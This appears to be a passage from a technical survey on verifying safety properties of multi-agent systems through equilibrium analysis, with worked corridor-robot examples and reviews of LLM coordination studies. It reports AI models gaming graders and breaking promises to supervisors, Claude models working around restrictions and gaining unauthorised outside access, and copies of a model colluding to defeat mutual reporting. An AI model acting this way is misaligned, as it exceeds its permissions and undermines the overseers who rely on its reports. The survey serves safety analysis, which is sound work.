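Two methods can handle the networks. Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. It is fast, but it can lose track of how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. If even the enlarged range is safe, the property holds; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The slower method translates the problem exactly into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and bound propagation can settle some of these variables in advance.

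Hosseini and colleagues tested their algorithms on single-agent and multi-agent environments from two standard libraries, Gymnasium and PettingZoo. On properties with a time limit, the algorithms were faster than earlier methods in every case, by up to a factor of ten.

The exact translation can grow quickly. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the translation may need one yes-or-no variable for each unit at each time step. Some of the policies that Adalat and colleagues trained have two hidden layers of 64 units. If these were ReLU units, a rough count gives up to 5,120 variables for two agents in a 20-step game like the stag hunt, and up to 512,000 for four agents in a 1,000-step game like the apple harvest. The policies use smooth units, so a verifier would first have to approximate them.

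A proof of this kind covers fixed policies and does not take the agents' goals into account, but the same method can check for a Nash equilibrium when the game is deterministic and the goals are yes-or-no. For each agent j that misses its goal, the verifier removes j's network and lets the environment choose j's actions freely. If it can prove that j's goal fails on every resulting run, j has no profitable deviation. In the corridor game, suppose both robots have learned to always go. With agent 2's network fixed, the verifier has to prove that agent 1 never delivers, whatever actions it takes. The model includes the networks' memory, so the proof also accounts for any punishments they have learned.

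If chance affects the outcome, this test can be much too strict, because it treats every lucky event as one that agent j could bring about. The test therefore fails whenever j has any chance of success. At the intersection, for example, the verifier would have to show that a deviating car fails even if all its own moves succeed and all the other cars' moves fail. Hosseini and colleagues describe verifying neural agents in probabilistic environments as related but separate work.

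## Whether learned agents play equilibria

A developer who has the trained policies can test them directly. Often, though, the policies do not exist yet, belong to other companies or will change with retraining, and the designer has only an A-Nash result for the model. To get from a passed check to a safe deployment, the designer then needs five premises:

1. The model contains the actions and observations that the agents really have.
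2. The goals written in the model are the ones the agents pursue.
3. The agents' joint behaviour is an equilibrium of the kind checked.
4. The agents deviate one at a time, not in groups.
5. The agents' strategies lie in the class checked, for example deterministic strategies with finite memory.

If all five premises are true, the deployed system follows an equilibrium run of the model, so the property holds. Premise 3 does not follow from the others. Two robots in the graded corridor can have exactly the actions and preferences in the model and still crash because each has not yet learned what the other does. Premise 3 therefore needs separate support, either a proof that the agents' way of learning leads to equilibrium or experiments with agents of the same kind.

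### Learning rules that never settle

Most learning agents observe their own rewards and the other agents' actions, but not the other agents' rewards. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if an agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. Their theorem covers deterministic rules, where the agents' current mixed strategies determine how each strategy changes next.

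The bit-matching game shows what can go wrong. Let agent 1 set its bit to 1 with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1 wants equal bits, so its chance of success is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which grows at rate 2q − 1 as p increases. Agent 2's chance grows at rate 1 − 2p as q increases. If each agent moves its probability at the rate at which it gains, then

dp/dt = 2q − 1 and dq/dt = 1 − 2p.

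The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. But under these equations the distance from that point never changes, so the agents circle it forever. If they adjust in steps instead of continuously, they spiral outwards.

The same obstacle appears at other mixed equilibria. Suppose we change only the other agents' payoffs, so that agent i's equilibrium mix shifts slightly. Agent i's own payoffs are the same, so an uncoupled rule must leave its strategy unchanged at both equilibria. Its own displacement from equilibrium therefore has no direct effect on how its strategy changes, and any correction has to come through the other agents' reactions. This means the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, as a steady return to equilibrium would require.

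Randomness and a little memory can overcome this. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best reply in them, and otherwise chooses at random.

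Suppose the robots follow this rule while playing the one-round corridor repeatedly. A crash gives each robot 0, going alone gives 2 and waiting gives 1, so every pure equilibrium is safe. Both robots choose at random until they have played the same equilibrium twice in a row, and then they keep to it. Each round of this search has a 1/4 chance of a crash, and on average the search takes ten rounds and includes 2.5 crashes. If the robots can continue after a crash, they are certain to settle on an equilibrium. If the first crash were permanent, they would have a 5/7 chance of crashing before they settled.

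Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction to uncoupled rules. They consider any deterministic, memoryless rule that moves the agents continuously through the space of mixed strategies, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of strategies does not, no such rule can draw the whole space into the loop in the way their definition of convergence requires.

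*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes a rule that reaches equilibrium from every starting point in every game, by picking an equilibrium and moving towards it in a straight line. Milionis and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they summarise it as saying that every rule has starting points that do not end up at an equilibrium. Their theorem excludes only a more demanding kind of convergence, which has to be uniform over a whole connected set of equilibria. They also prove a version for ε-equilibria, with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This version applies to a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on numerical coincidences in the payoffs.

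The straight-line rule is useless for learning because the agents would have to compute an equilibrium before their first step. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for two players. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this computational hardness is the real barrier to learning. Specifically, they conjecture that if some rule always converged to Nash equilibrium and each step took polynomial time, then P would equal PPAD, even if the rule needed exponentially many steps. They prove this for the straight-line rule. For a second family of rules, they show that polynomial-time steps would imply NP = RP, which complexity theorists also consider unlikely.

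### Games in which learning works

Learning agents reach an equilibrium much more easily in some classes of games, though the outcome can still depend on when they update. In a *potential game*, there is a function P of the joint action such that when one agent alone changes its action, its gain equals the change in P. The one-round corridor is a potential game, with P = 1 if exactly one robot goes and P = 0 otherwise. If the robots revise their choices one at a time, each improvement raises P, so they reach a safe equilibrium after at most one change. If both revise at once, they may alternate forever between both going and both waiting, and crash in every second round.

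In two-player zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of many simple learners approach an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues list newer methods, such as optimistic mirror descent, whose current strategies also converge. Equilibria in these games are also interchangeable, meaning that if (σ₁, σ₂) and (τ₁, τ₂) are equilibria, so is (σ₁, τ₂). Two agents that learned different equilibria therefore still play an equilibrium when they meet. Most systems with a cooperation property are not zero-sum, since their agents can gain together.

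In Nash-Q learning, agents estimate the payoffs of every joint action in every state and compute an equilibrium of those estimates. Adalat and colleagues prove that, in general games of limited length with temporal goals, exploitability goes to zero if the agents keep trying every joint action in every state and small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the payoffs of the selected equilibrium. The second condition can fail when two equilibria are nearly tied, because noise may switch the selection from one to the other. In the experiments, Nash-Q finished only on the stag hunt and hit a 96-hour limit on the other games. The neural-network methods that did finish have no general guarantee of convergence.

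### What no-regret learning guarantees

A weaker guarantee holds in every game. After T rounds, agent i's average regret is the amount per round that it would have gained by playing the best single action throughout, against the actions that the others actually took:

Rᵢ = max over a of (1/T) · Σₜ [uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)].

Here aᵗ is the joint action in round t. A *no-regret* rule ensures that Rᵢ approaches zero or falls below it, whatever the other agents do.

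Let D be the distribution that gives each joint action its frequency over the T rounds. If every Rᵢ is at most ε, then D is a coarse correlated equilibrium with a tolerance of ε, because Rᵢ is the most agent i could gain by committing to a fixed action. The agents can reach this equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) had earlier described a rule that leads to the smaller set of correlated equilibria.

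In the repeated one-round corridor, suppose the robots cycle through three rounds in which agent 1 goes alone, then agent 2 goes alone, then both go. Each robot earns 2, 1 and 0 in some order, an average of 1. Always waiting would also have earned 1, and always going only 2/3, so neither robot has any regret. Yet they crash in a third of all rounds, which is more than the worst-case crash rate over pure equilibria (0) or over mixed ones (1/4).

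A check for no-regret learners should therefore cover all coarse correlated equilibria, with a tolerance ε at least as large as the agents' average regret. In the corridor, crashes then occur in at most (1 + 2ε)/3 of all rounds. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret rule, keeps expected average regret in this game below about 0.012 after 10,000 rounds, so the expected share of crashes is at most 34.1%. In a game with many steps, an "action" in this argument is a complete strategy for one episode.

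This guarantee is about averages over the whole history, so it cannot establish G ¬c, because a single crash hardly affects the average. It also does not apply to the last policy, which is usually the one a developer deploys. In the bit-matching game, the agents' average over a full circle is exactly the equilibrium, but wherever they stop, they are as far from it as when they started. Milionis and colleagues cite games in which no-regret learners behave chaotically from round to round while their averages converge.

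### Two safe conventions that crash together

Even agents that have all learned an equilibrium may not form one when they meet. In the graded corridor, each robot prefers delivering forever to starving, and starving to crashing, and every pure equilibrium is safe. Suppose one company trains a pair A, in which agent 1 goes in odd rounds and agent 2 in even rounds. Another company trains a pair B with the opposite habit. Each pair plays an equilibrium and delivers forever. A customer then buys one robot from each company:

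| Agent 1 from | Agent 2 from | Result |
|--|--|--|
| A | A | both deliver forever |
| B | B | both deliver forever |
| A | B | crash in round 1 |
| B | A | crash in round 2 |

The A-Nash result is still correct because neither mixed pair is in equilibrium. Each robot would have done better by always waiting. But premise 3 is false, even though each robot learned a strategy that is optimal against the partner it trained with.

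The two habits are conventions in the philosopher David Lewis's sense. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises these as self-sustaining regularities that settle a coordination problem with several solutions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) detects conventions with a cross-play matrix, a table like the one above that records how well each policy performs when paired with each of the others.

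To cover mixed pairs in advance, a check would have to include every profile in which each strategy belongs to some equilibrium, possibly a different one for each. Safety fails this check in the graded corridor. For each robot, there is an equilibrium in which it always goes and the other always waits, so the check includes the profile in which both always go.

Giving both robots the same program does not help if the program is deterministic and treats the two roles alike, because the robots then make the same choice in every round and either crash or never deliver. A random choice can break the tie. Suppose each robot goes with probability p in every round until exactly one has gone, after which they take turns. The probability of a crash is p/(2 − p), which is about 0.5% for p = 0.01, and the robots wait about 50 rounds on average before anyone goes. A smaller p makes a crash less likely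 but the wait longer.

### Separately developed agents in experiments

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can avoid coordination failures with partners they have never met. Its example of such a failure is a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. All players in the paper's games share one reward, so a conflict of interests cannot explain a bad result.

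In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, or take a penalty of 5 to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either convention, "light means cat" or "light means dog", works perfectly for players who share it. Strangers do best if Alice removes the wall, which guarantees a total of 5.

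Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs for both roles. On average, a program scored 9.75 when paired with itself, 2.41 with a program from another run of the same model, and −0.51 with a program from a different model. Many of the models looked for a natural convention in alphabetical order, but they disagreed about whether to order "off" and "on" as words or as 0 and 1. Giving every model the same instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions raised the average score between different models to 4.46.

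In a game similar to the corridor, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Here the models chose each move directly, and each played with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 failed in 10% of episodes and Grok 4.1 Fast in 14%. With the instruction against arbitrary conventions, Grok's failure rate rose to 30%, because each player waited for the other to step onto the bridge first.

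Newer models do far better. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model two hours to write, test and revise a program for Overcooked V2, a game in which two players cook together. The models could test a program only with itself, but their instructions were to make it work with unknown partners. These are the average scores over six kitchen layouts:

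| Method | Same run | Different runs |
|--|--|--|
| Reinforcement learning by self-play | 170.7 | −17.0 |
| Other-Play | 141.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181.2 | 159.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 177.8 | 156.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179.3 | 170.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 184.8 | 175.5 |

Agents trained by conventional self-play lose their entire score when paired with a partner from another training run. Other-Play tries to prevent this by randomly relabelling the symmetric parts of a game during training, so that agents cannot rely on the labels. Seier and colleagues extended it to agents with separate rewards, to stop them from agreeing on a first guess before they had any information.

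The programs from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lose only about 5% of their score across runs, and they work well with each other. Some of them signal a convention, detect when the partner does not follow it and switch to another. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain this, since Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs performed well on two new ones.

The instructions make a large difference, however. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with their own partner, the more capable models showed a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. A developer who optimises its agents only to work with each other therefore cannot assume they will work well with other agents.

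Agents that play well with partners from other training runs can still play badly with other kinds of partner. In the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, agents trained with one reinforcement-learning method scored 24.48 with their own training partners and 24.43 with partners from other runs, but only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the same bot, and 20.25 after the model had read a description of the conventions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found no meaningful difference between pairing runs of one implementation and pairing independent implementations of the same algorithm. That finding is consistent with the Hanabi scores, because the bot does not come from the same algorithm as the trained agents.

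### How closely language models follow equilibrium play

In games where interests conflict, the evidence is mixed. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is about the easiest test of rational play, because bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others do. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time, and the other did so only once. The second model's bids were usually close, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the errors probably reduced payoffs only slightly. Its play may well have been an ε-equilibrium for a small ε, though it was not an exact equilibrium.

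Other departures from equilibrium are larger and sometimes benefit everyone. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen models in one-shot games without communication, telling each that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games with two to ten actions, two frontier models consistently earned more than the Nash benchmark and came close to the best joint outcome in several types of game. Most open-weight models made only partial gains. Performance fell sharply in team games with four or more agents. A designer who had checked only the benchmark equilibrium would not have examined the behaviour that produced the higher payoffs.

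The prompt can determine how agents play. According to *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), most models follow an explicit instruction to play a best response. If the prompt instead asks them to maximise their own payoff over several rounds, and mentions that the game is not zero-sum, they tend to maximise the total payoff and do not move towards Nash equilibrium. One could describe such agents as playing an equilibrium of a different game, in which everyone values the total. Premise 2 would then be at fault, but the original check would be just as unreliable.

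Results also depend on which models play together. *When Agents Lie* (2026) placed a minority of one model in a group of another. In its Diners game, Claude agents among GPT agents earned the same as the majority. Among Llama agents, they earned 3.09 to 4.04 more than the majority, depending on their position in the group. The title of another study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), describes a similar split between models from different providers and generations. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about a group that includes other models.

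The strongest positive result is a theorem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) about agents that play the same game repeatedly and form beliefs about one another's strategies. Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws one hypothesis from them at random and plays a best response to it. Kang argues that this procedure describes language models better than exact maximisation does, and proves that agents following it eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

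The proof assumes that the agents see every action and that their initial beliefs do not rule out what the others will do. The theorem also does not apply to games where Φᵢ < φᵢ for every agent i. Here φᵢ is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold agent i by randomising, and Φᵢ is the most that agent i can secure by fixing one action in advance and letting the others reply in their own interest. The theorem covers the one-round corridor, where φᵢ = 1 and Φᵢ = 2, because a robot that commits to going makes the other wait. It does not cover the bit-matching game, where φᵢ = 1/2 and Φᵢ = 0.

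Kang tested the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a marketing game. A version that only predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it could reach single-round equilibria but could not sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards, whereas a version that followed the full sampling procedure could. In all the tests, the model played against a copy of itself with the same procedure, so the results provide little evidence about agents from different developers. The procedure is also an addition to the model, and ordinary models often depart from equilibrium, according to Kang's review of earlier work, including several experiments from 2025. The review also found that cooperation between ordinary models can break down after small changes to the prompt.

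Even where the theorem applies, the agents can play badly for any number of rounds before they converge, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. For a property such as G ¬c, the main risk of violation may be in those early rounds.

### Equilibrium as a benchmark

Kang argues that Nash equilibrium is a natural benchmark whether or not agents always reach it, because play lacks even the most basic form of stability if some agent could gain by changing its strategy.

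This defence is right about part of what a check provides. An A-Nash check passes exactly when, in every profile whose run violates φ, at least one agent could do better by changing its own strategy. This condition does not predict what the agents will play. In the graded corridor, it means that whenever two robots crash, at least one owner has a reason to change their robot. That is useful when a failure can recur and the owners can learn from it, as when delivery robots block each other every morning, but much less useful when the first failure is the one that matters.

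The incentive to deviate also has to be large enough for someone to act on, and someone has to find the better strategy. A designer can allow for gains too small to act on by checking the property in every ε-equilibrium, with ε set to the smallest gain that would make an owner retrain an agent. If the property holds in all of them, then whenever it is violated, some agent could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

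A failed check relies even less on premise 3. In the original corridor game, it is an equilibrium for both robots to always go. A robot that learns against a partner that always goes receives no reward whatever it tries, so retraining one robot at a time gives it no reason to start waiting instead of crashing. The designer can fix this flaw in the incentives without first predicting how often agents will end up in this equilibrium.

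## Whether the goals, actions and independence in the model match real agents

Any equilibrium that agents reach is an equilibrium for their actual goals, actions and observations. An A-Nash check covers that equilibrium only if the designer's model contains the same ones.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Developers choose a reward for training an agent, but they do not write the agent's goal directly. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the reward. Agents with different goals can earn the same reward in every training episode, yet the answer to A-Nash can depend on which goals they have.

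In the version of the corridor game in which only agent 1 has a detour, the safety property G ¬c holds in every equilibrium, because agent 1 can secure its goal of delivering forever. Now suppose that agent 1's training episodes ended at its first delivery. Training then could not distinguish the goal GF d1 (deliver forever) from F d1 (deliver once). If the robot learned F d1, the following profile is an equilibrium:

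1. In the first round, agent 1 takes the detour and agent 2 goes, so both deliver.
2. From then on both always go, so they crash in the second round.

Agent 1 has already achieved its goal. Agent 2 does not achieve its goal and cannot do so alone, because agent 1 goes in every later round. Misdescribing one goal has changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

Language models can learn a substitute goal of this kind. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models come to pursue the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores them in training. Such a model behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards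 completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. These are the shares of broken promises for two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|--|--|--|
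| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both checkpoints come from a training run without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it.

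Good behaviour in tests cannot prove which goal a model has. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but refrains because it expects a grader to notice. It behaves as intended, but might not if it believed nobody was checking.

Training can also spread habits that nobody rewards. Suppose a robot never yields in half of its training attempts, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share in which the robot never yields rises from 50% to 60% in one step. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports this effect in a small simulated policy. A trait absent from the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with the quality that earned reward, and rarer when the correlation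 was negative.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. If such measurements become reliable, a designer could use them to choose which goals to include in the model. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If that is right, a designer should be least confident in the goals the model assigns to general-purpose agents.

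### Checking a range of goals

A designer who is unsure of the agents' goals can run the check once for each possible combination. If each of n agents has k candidate goals, there are kⁿ combinations, so two robots with three candidate goals each require nine checks. This works only if each agent's true goal is among its candidates.

Another method covers every possible goal of one agent in a single check. The designer replaces that agent's goal with "true", which every run satisfies. The agent then never has a reason to deviate, so an equilibrium only requires that no *other* agent can gain by deviating. Every equilibrium under the agent's real goal meets this condition, so a property that holds in every equilibrium of the modified game also holds in every equilibrium under the real goal, whatever it is. The designer still has to run Non-Emptiness on plausible goals, because the game might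 have no equilibrium under the agent's real goal.

The graded corridor, where each robot prefers starving to crashing, passes this test for safety. If agent 1's goal is "true", agent 2 can still avoid crashing by always waiting, so no equilibrium contains a crash. The detour version fails the test because its safety depended on agent 1's goal of delivering forever.

Replacing a goal with "true" makes the check stricter, and replacing all of them turns it into ordinary model checking. The graded corridor tolerates any mistake about one robot's goal but not a mistake about both, since it fails if both goals are "true". Mistakes about both are a real risk if the robots come from the same training run.

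### Moves that the model leaves out

The designer also has to list what the agents can do, and capable agents find moves nobody listed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools, and submitting a form on a real website when they should not have. The company found minimal real-world impact. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

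Sometimes the formal model misdescribes the environment before the agent does anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable as a point about how often agents will cause harm, but a formal model built on the assumption of no internet access would still have been wrong, whatever the agent's goals.

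Omitting one action from the model can reverse the result of a check. Suppose each robot in the graded corridor can also *force* its way through, which causes a crash whatever the other robot does. If both robots always force, neither can prevent the crash by changing its own strategy, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium and the safety check fails. The check passed without this action only because a robot could always avoid a crash by waiting.

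In ordinary model checking, a designer who is unsure about an action can include it. If G ¬c holds on every run with the extra action, it also holds on every run without it. This precaution does not work for A-Nash, because an extra action can remove bad equilibria. Safety fails in the original corridor game but holds once agent 1 has a detour, so a designer who wrongly assumed that the detour existed would approve an unsafe system. A cautious designer can include an agent's doubtful actions and also replace that agent's goal with "true". The extra actions can then add equilibria but cannot remove any, because the agent has no reason to deviate and the other agents' options stay the same.

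### Copies of one model

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. But many deployed agents are copies of one model, and copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and avoided a nearly empty one. The average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so the group was far from equilibrium. Yet choosing between congested roads is a potential game, in which agents that revise their choices one at a time always reach an equilibrium. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes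 and the people 44, because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

Copies do not have to communicate for this to happen. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), all 24 groups that saw a shared record of success chose the same option unanimously. In a separate test, the average loss from such crowding matched the loss expected if each agent had drawn its choice from the same lopsided probabilities.

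For copies, the relevant equilibria are those where every copy uses the same strategy. In the one-round corridor, two copies with identical instructions and no way to tell their roles apart cannot play either of the safe pure equilibria, where only one robot goes. They can therefore play only the mixed equilibrium, where they crash with probability 1/4.

Copies might also reason about one another. An agent that knows it faces a copy of itself may conclude that the copy will choose whatever it chooses, and so compare only the outcomes in which both do the same. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. It could undermine a designer who relies on agents to oversee each other. Suppose two copies have both broken a rule, and each decides once whether to report the other:

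| | Agent 2 reports | Agent 2 stays silent |
|--|--|--|
| **Agent 1 reports** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 stays silent** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each agent does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report in the only Nash equilibrium. The property "somebody reports" therefore passes A-Nash, and not vacuously, because an equilibrium exists. But copies that expect each other to make the same choice compare a payoff of 1 if both report with 2 if both stay silent. They both stay silent, and the property fails.

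Strong equilibrium, which also considers joint deviations, does not solve the problem here. Both agents would gain by moving together from reporting to silence, but each would then gain by reporting alone, so no strong equilibrium exists and the property holds vacuously. Checking the core does reveal the problem, because its only profile is the one in which both agents stay silent. An agent that reported alone could not guarantee itself more than 1, because the other could respond by reporting too.

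Evidence that current models collude in this way is limited. Superrational reasoning could explain why two frontier models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* did better than the Nash benchmark against copies of themselves. In the four incidents with the misconfigured internet connection, Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents, but each incident involved only one instance.

### What experiments with groups of agents show

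A group of agents can do poorly whether or not its members are in equilibrium. In the reporting game, both agents get less in the equilibrium than they could have had together. On the crowded road, the agents did badly because they were not in equilibrium. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change one agent at a time and measure whether it does better by its own goal.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which a single agent served everyone. The agents shared resources such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order. Separate agents produced worse group outcomes in all four environments. Some stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

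This comparison changes all the agents at once, so it cannot show whether any of them could have gained by changing its behavior alone. One of the remedies suggests that conflicting interests were not the whole problem. More of the failed group orders succeeded when agents had to read their messages before ordering than when the researchers just reran the task. Testing directly for equilibrium would take a lot of computation. *Worse Together* reports that one pass through the benchmark's 74 scenarios with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens. The test would need further runs for each agent and each alternative strategy.

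*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that all had the same goals, so conflicting interests cannot explain its results. In one task, a project manager and eight coders, all copies of one model, built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. When the task was to build a news recommender, the same model's safety score fell by only 3 points.

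Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. Across models, a single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference shrank to 0.039 once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole sepsis program raised a team's score by 0.264. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results less well.

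This last result does not establish that the original teams were out of equilibrium, although changing one agent seemed to improve the outcome for all. A safer program cost more, so a higher safety score does not mean that the team came closer to its goals overall. The safety lead also had new authority over the other coders' files, which an agent deviating alone would not have.

The experiment is more informative about goals. A coder in a team often behaved as if its goal were to finish its own part, while the same AI model working alone looked after the whole system. A designer who infers an agent's goal from single-agent tests may therefore give the agent the wrong goal when modeling a team.

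### Randomness, memory and private information

EVE considers deterministic strategies with finite memory that respond to every action. Of these assumptions, finite memory is the least problematic for language models, because a model that reads a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary can be in only finitely many situations. This number is extremely large, but the procedure sets no limit on the size of a strategy.

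Randomness matters more because language models usually sample their output. A check that covers only deterministic strategies misses mixed equilibria like the one in the one-round corridor. Developers can remove most of the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but identical copies then lose one way to break ties.

Real agents also have private instructions, messages and reasoning. *CooperBench* reports that coding agents' success rate fell by 30% on average when they worked together instead of alone, partly because they had wrong expectations about one another's plans and observations. Rational verification with private information is undecidable for three or more agents, but a check that assumes full observation can sometimes replace it.

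Suppose the game and all strategies are deterministic and the agents know the initial state. In any equilibrium where agents see only part of what happens, letting one agent see everything would give it no new options, because the others' strategies are fixed and it can already predict the result of any sequence of its actions. The same strategies therefore form an equilibrium under full observation, so a property that holds in every equilibrium with full observation also holds in every equilibrium with partial observation. This is why, in the alarm example, F alarm could pass when agents saw only states and fail when they saw actions, but not the reverse.

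The argument fails when an agent has private information about something unpredictable. Suppose a user's coin toss sends agent 1 to dock A or dock B, and agent 2 wants to go to the same dock. The two meet in every equilibrium if agent 2 can see the coin, but if it can't, there is an equilibrium in which agent 2 always chooses dock A and they miss each other half the time. Assistants that act on private requests from different users are often in this position, so the designer has to model what each assistant can see.

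### Agents that choose imperfectly

In a bounded-rationality model, agents make mistakes according to a rule instead of always choosing the best action. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(u(a)/τ), where u(a) is its expected payoff given how the others behave. The temperature τ controls how often the agent makes mistakes, and mistakes that lose more expected payoff are rarer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a resting point of learning with a fixed temperature, so it is more closely connected to training than exact equilibrium is.

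Take the one-round corridor again, but let a crash give each robot −8 instead of 0. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each robot goes with probability 0.1, and they crash 1% of the time. If both robots instead follow the quantal rule with τ = 1 and go with the same probability q, then

q / (1 − q) = e^(1 − 10q).

The solution is q ≈ 0.224, so they crash about 5% of the time. Imperfect choice raises the crash rate of this symmetric equilibrium fivefold.

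A designer could estimate τ from observed play and check the property over the resulting equilibria, though none of the tools compared above supports this concept. The rule also assumes that agents make mistakes independently. The agents on the crowded road all made the same serious mistake at once, which would be extremely unlikely if their errors were independent.

### Monitoring the assumptions at run time

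A designer can check for errors in the model while the agents run, instead of proving in advance that it is right. A monitor can compare each action with the list in the model, and each new state with the one that the transition function predicts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, a real-time check that stops a task if a test unexpectedly has internet access. The company's earlier retrospective search for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

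Monitoring works less well for the other premises. A monitor can detect that several agents changed their behaviour in the same round, which may indicate a joint deviation, but it cannot observe a threat that no agent has carried out. It also cannot determine from any finite record whether a robot's goal is to deliver forever or only a thousand times.

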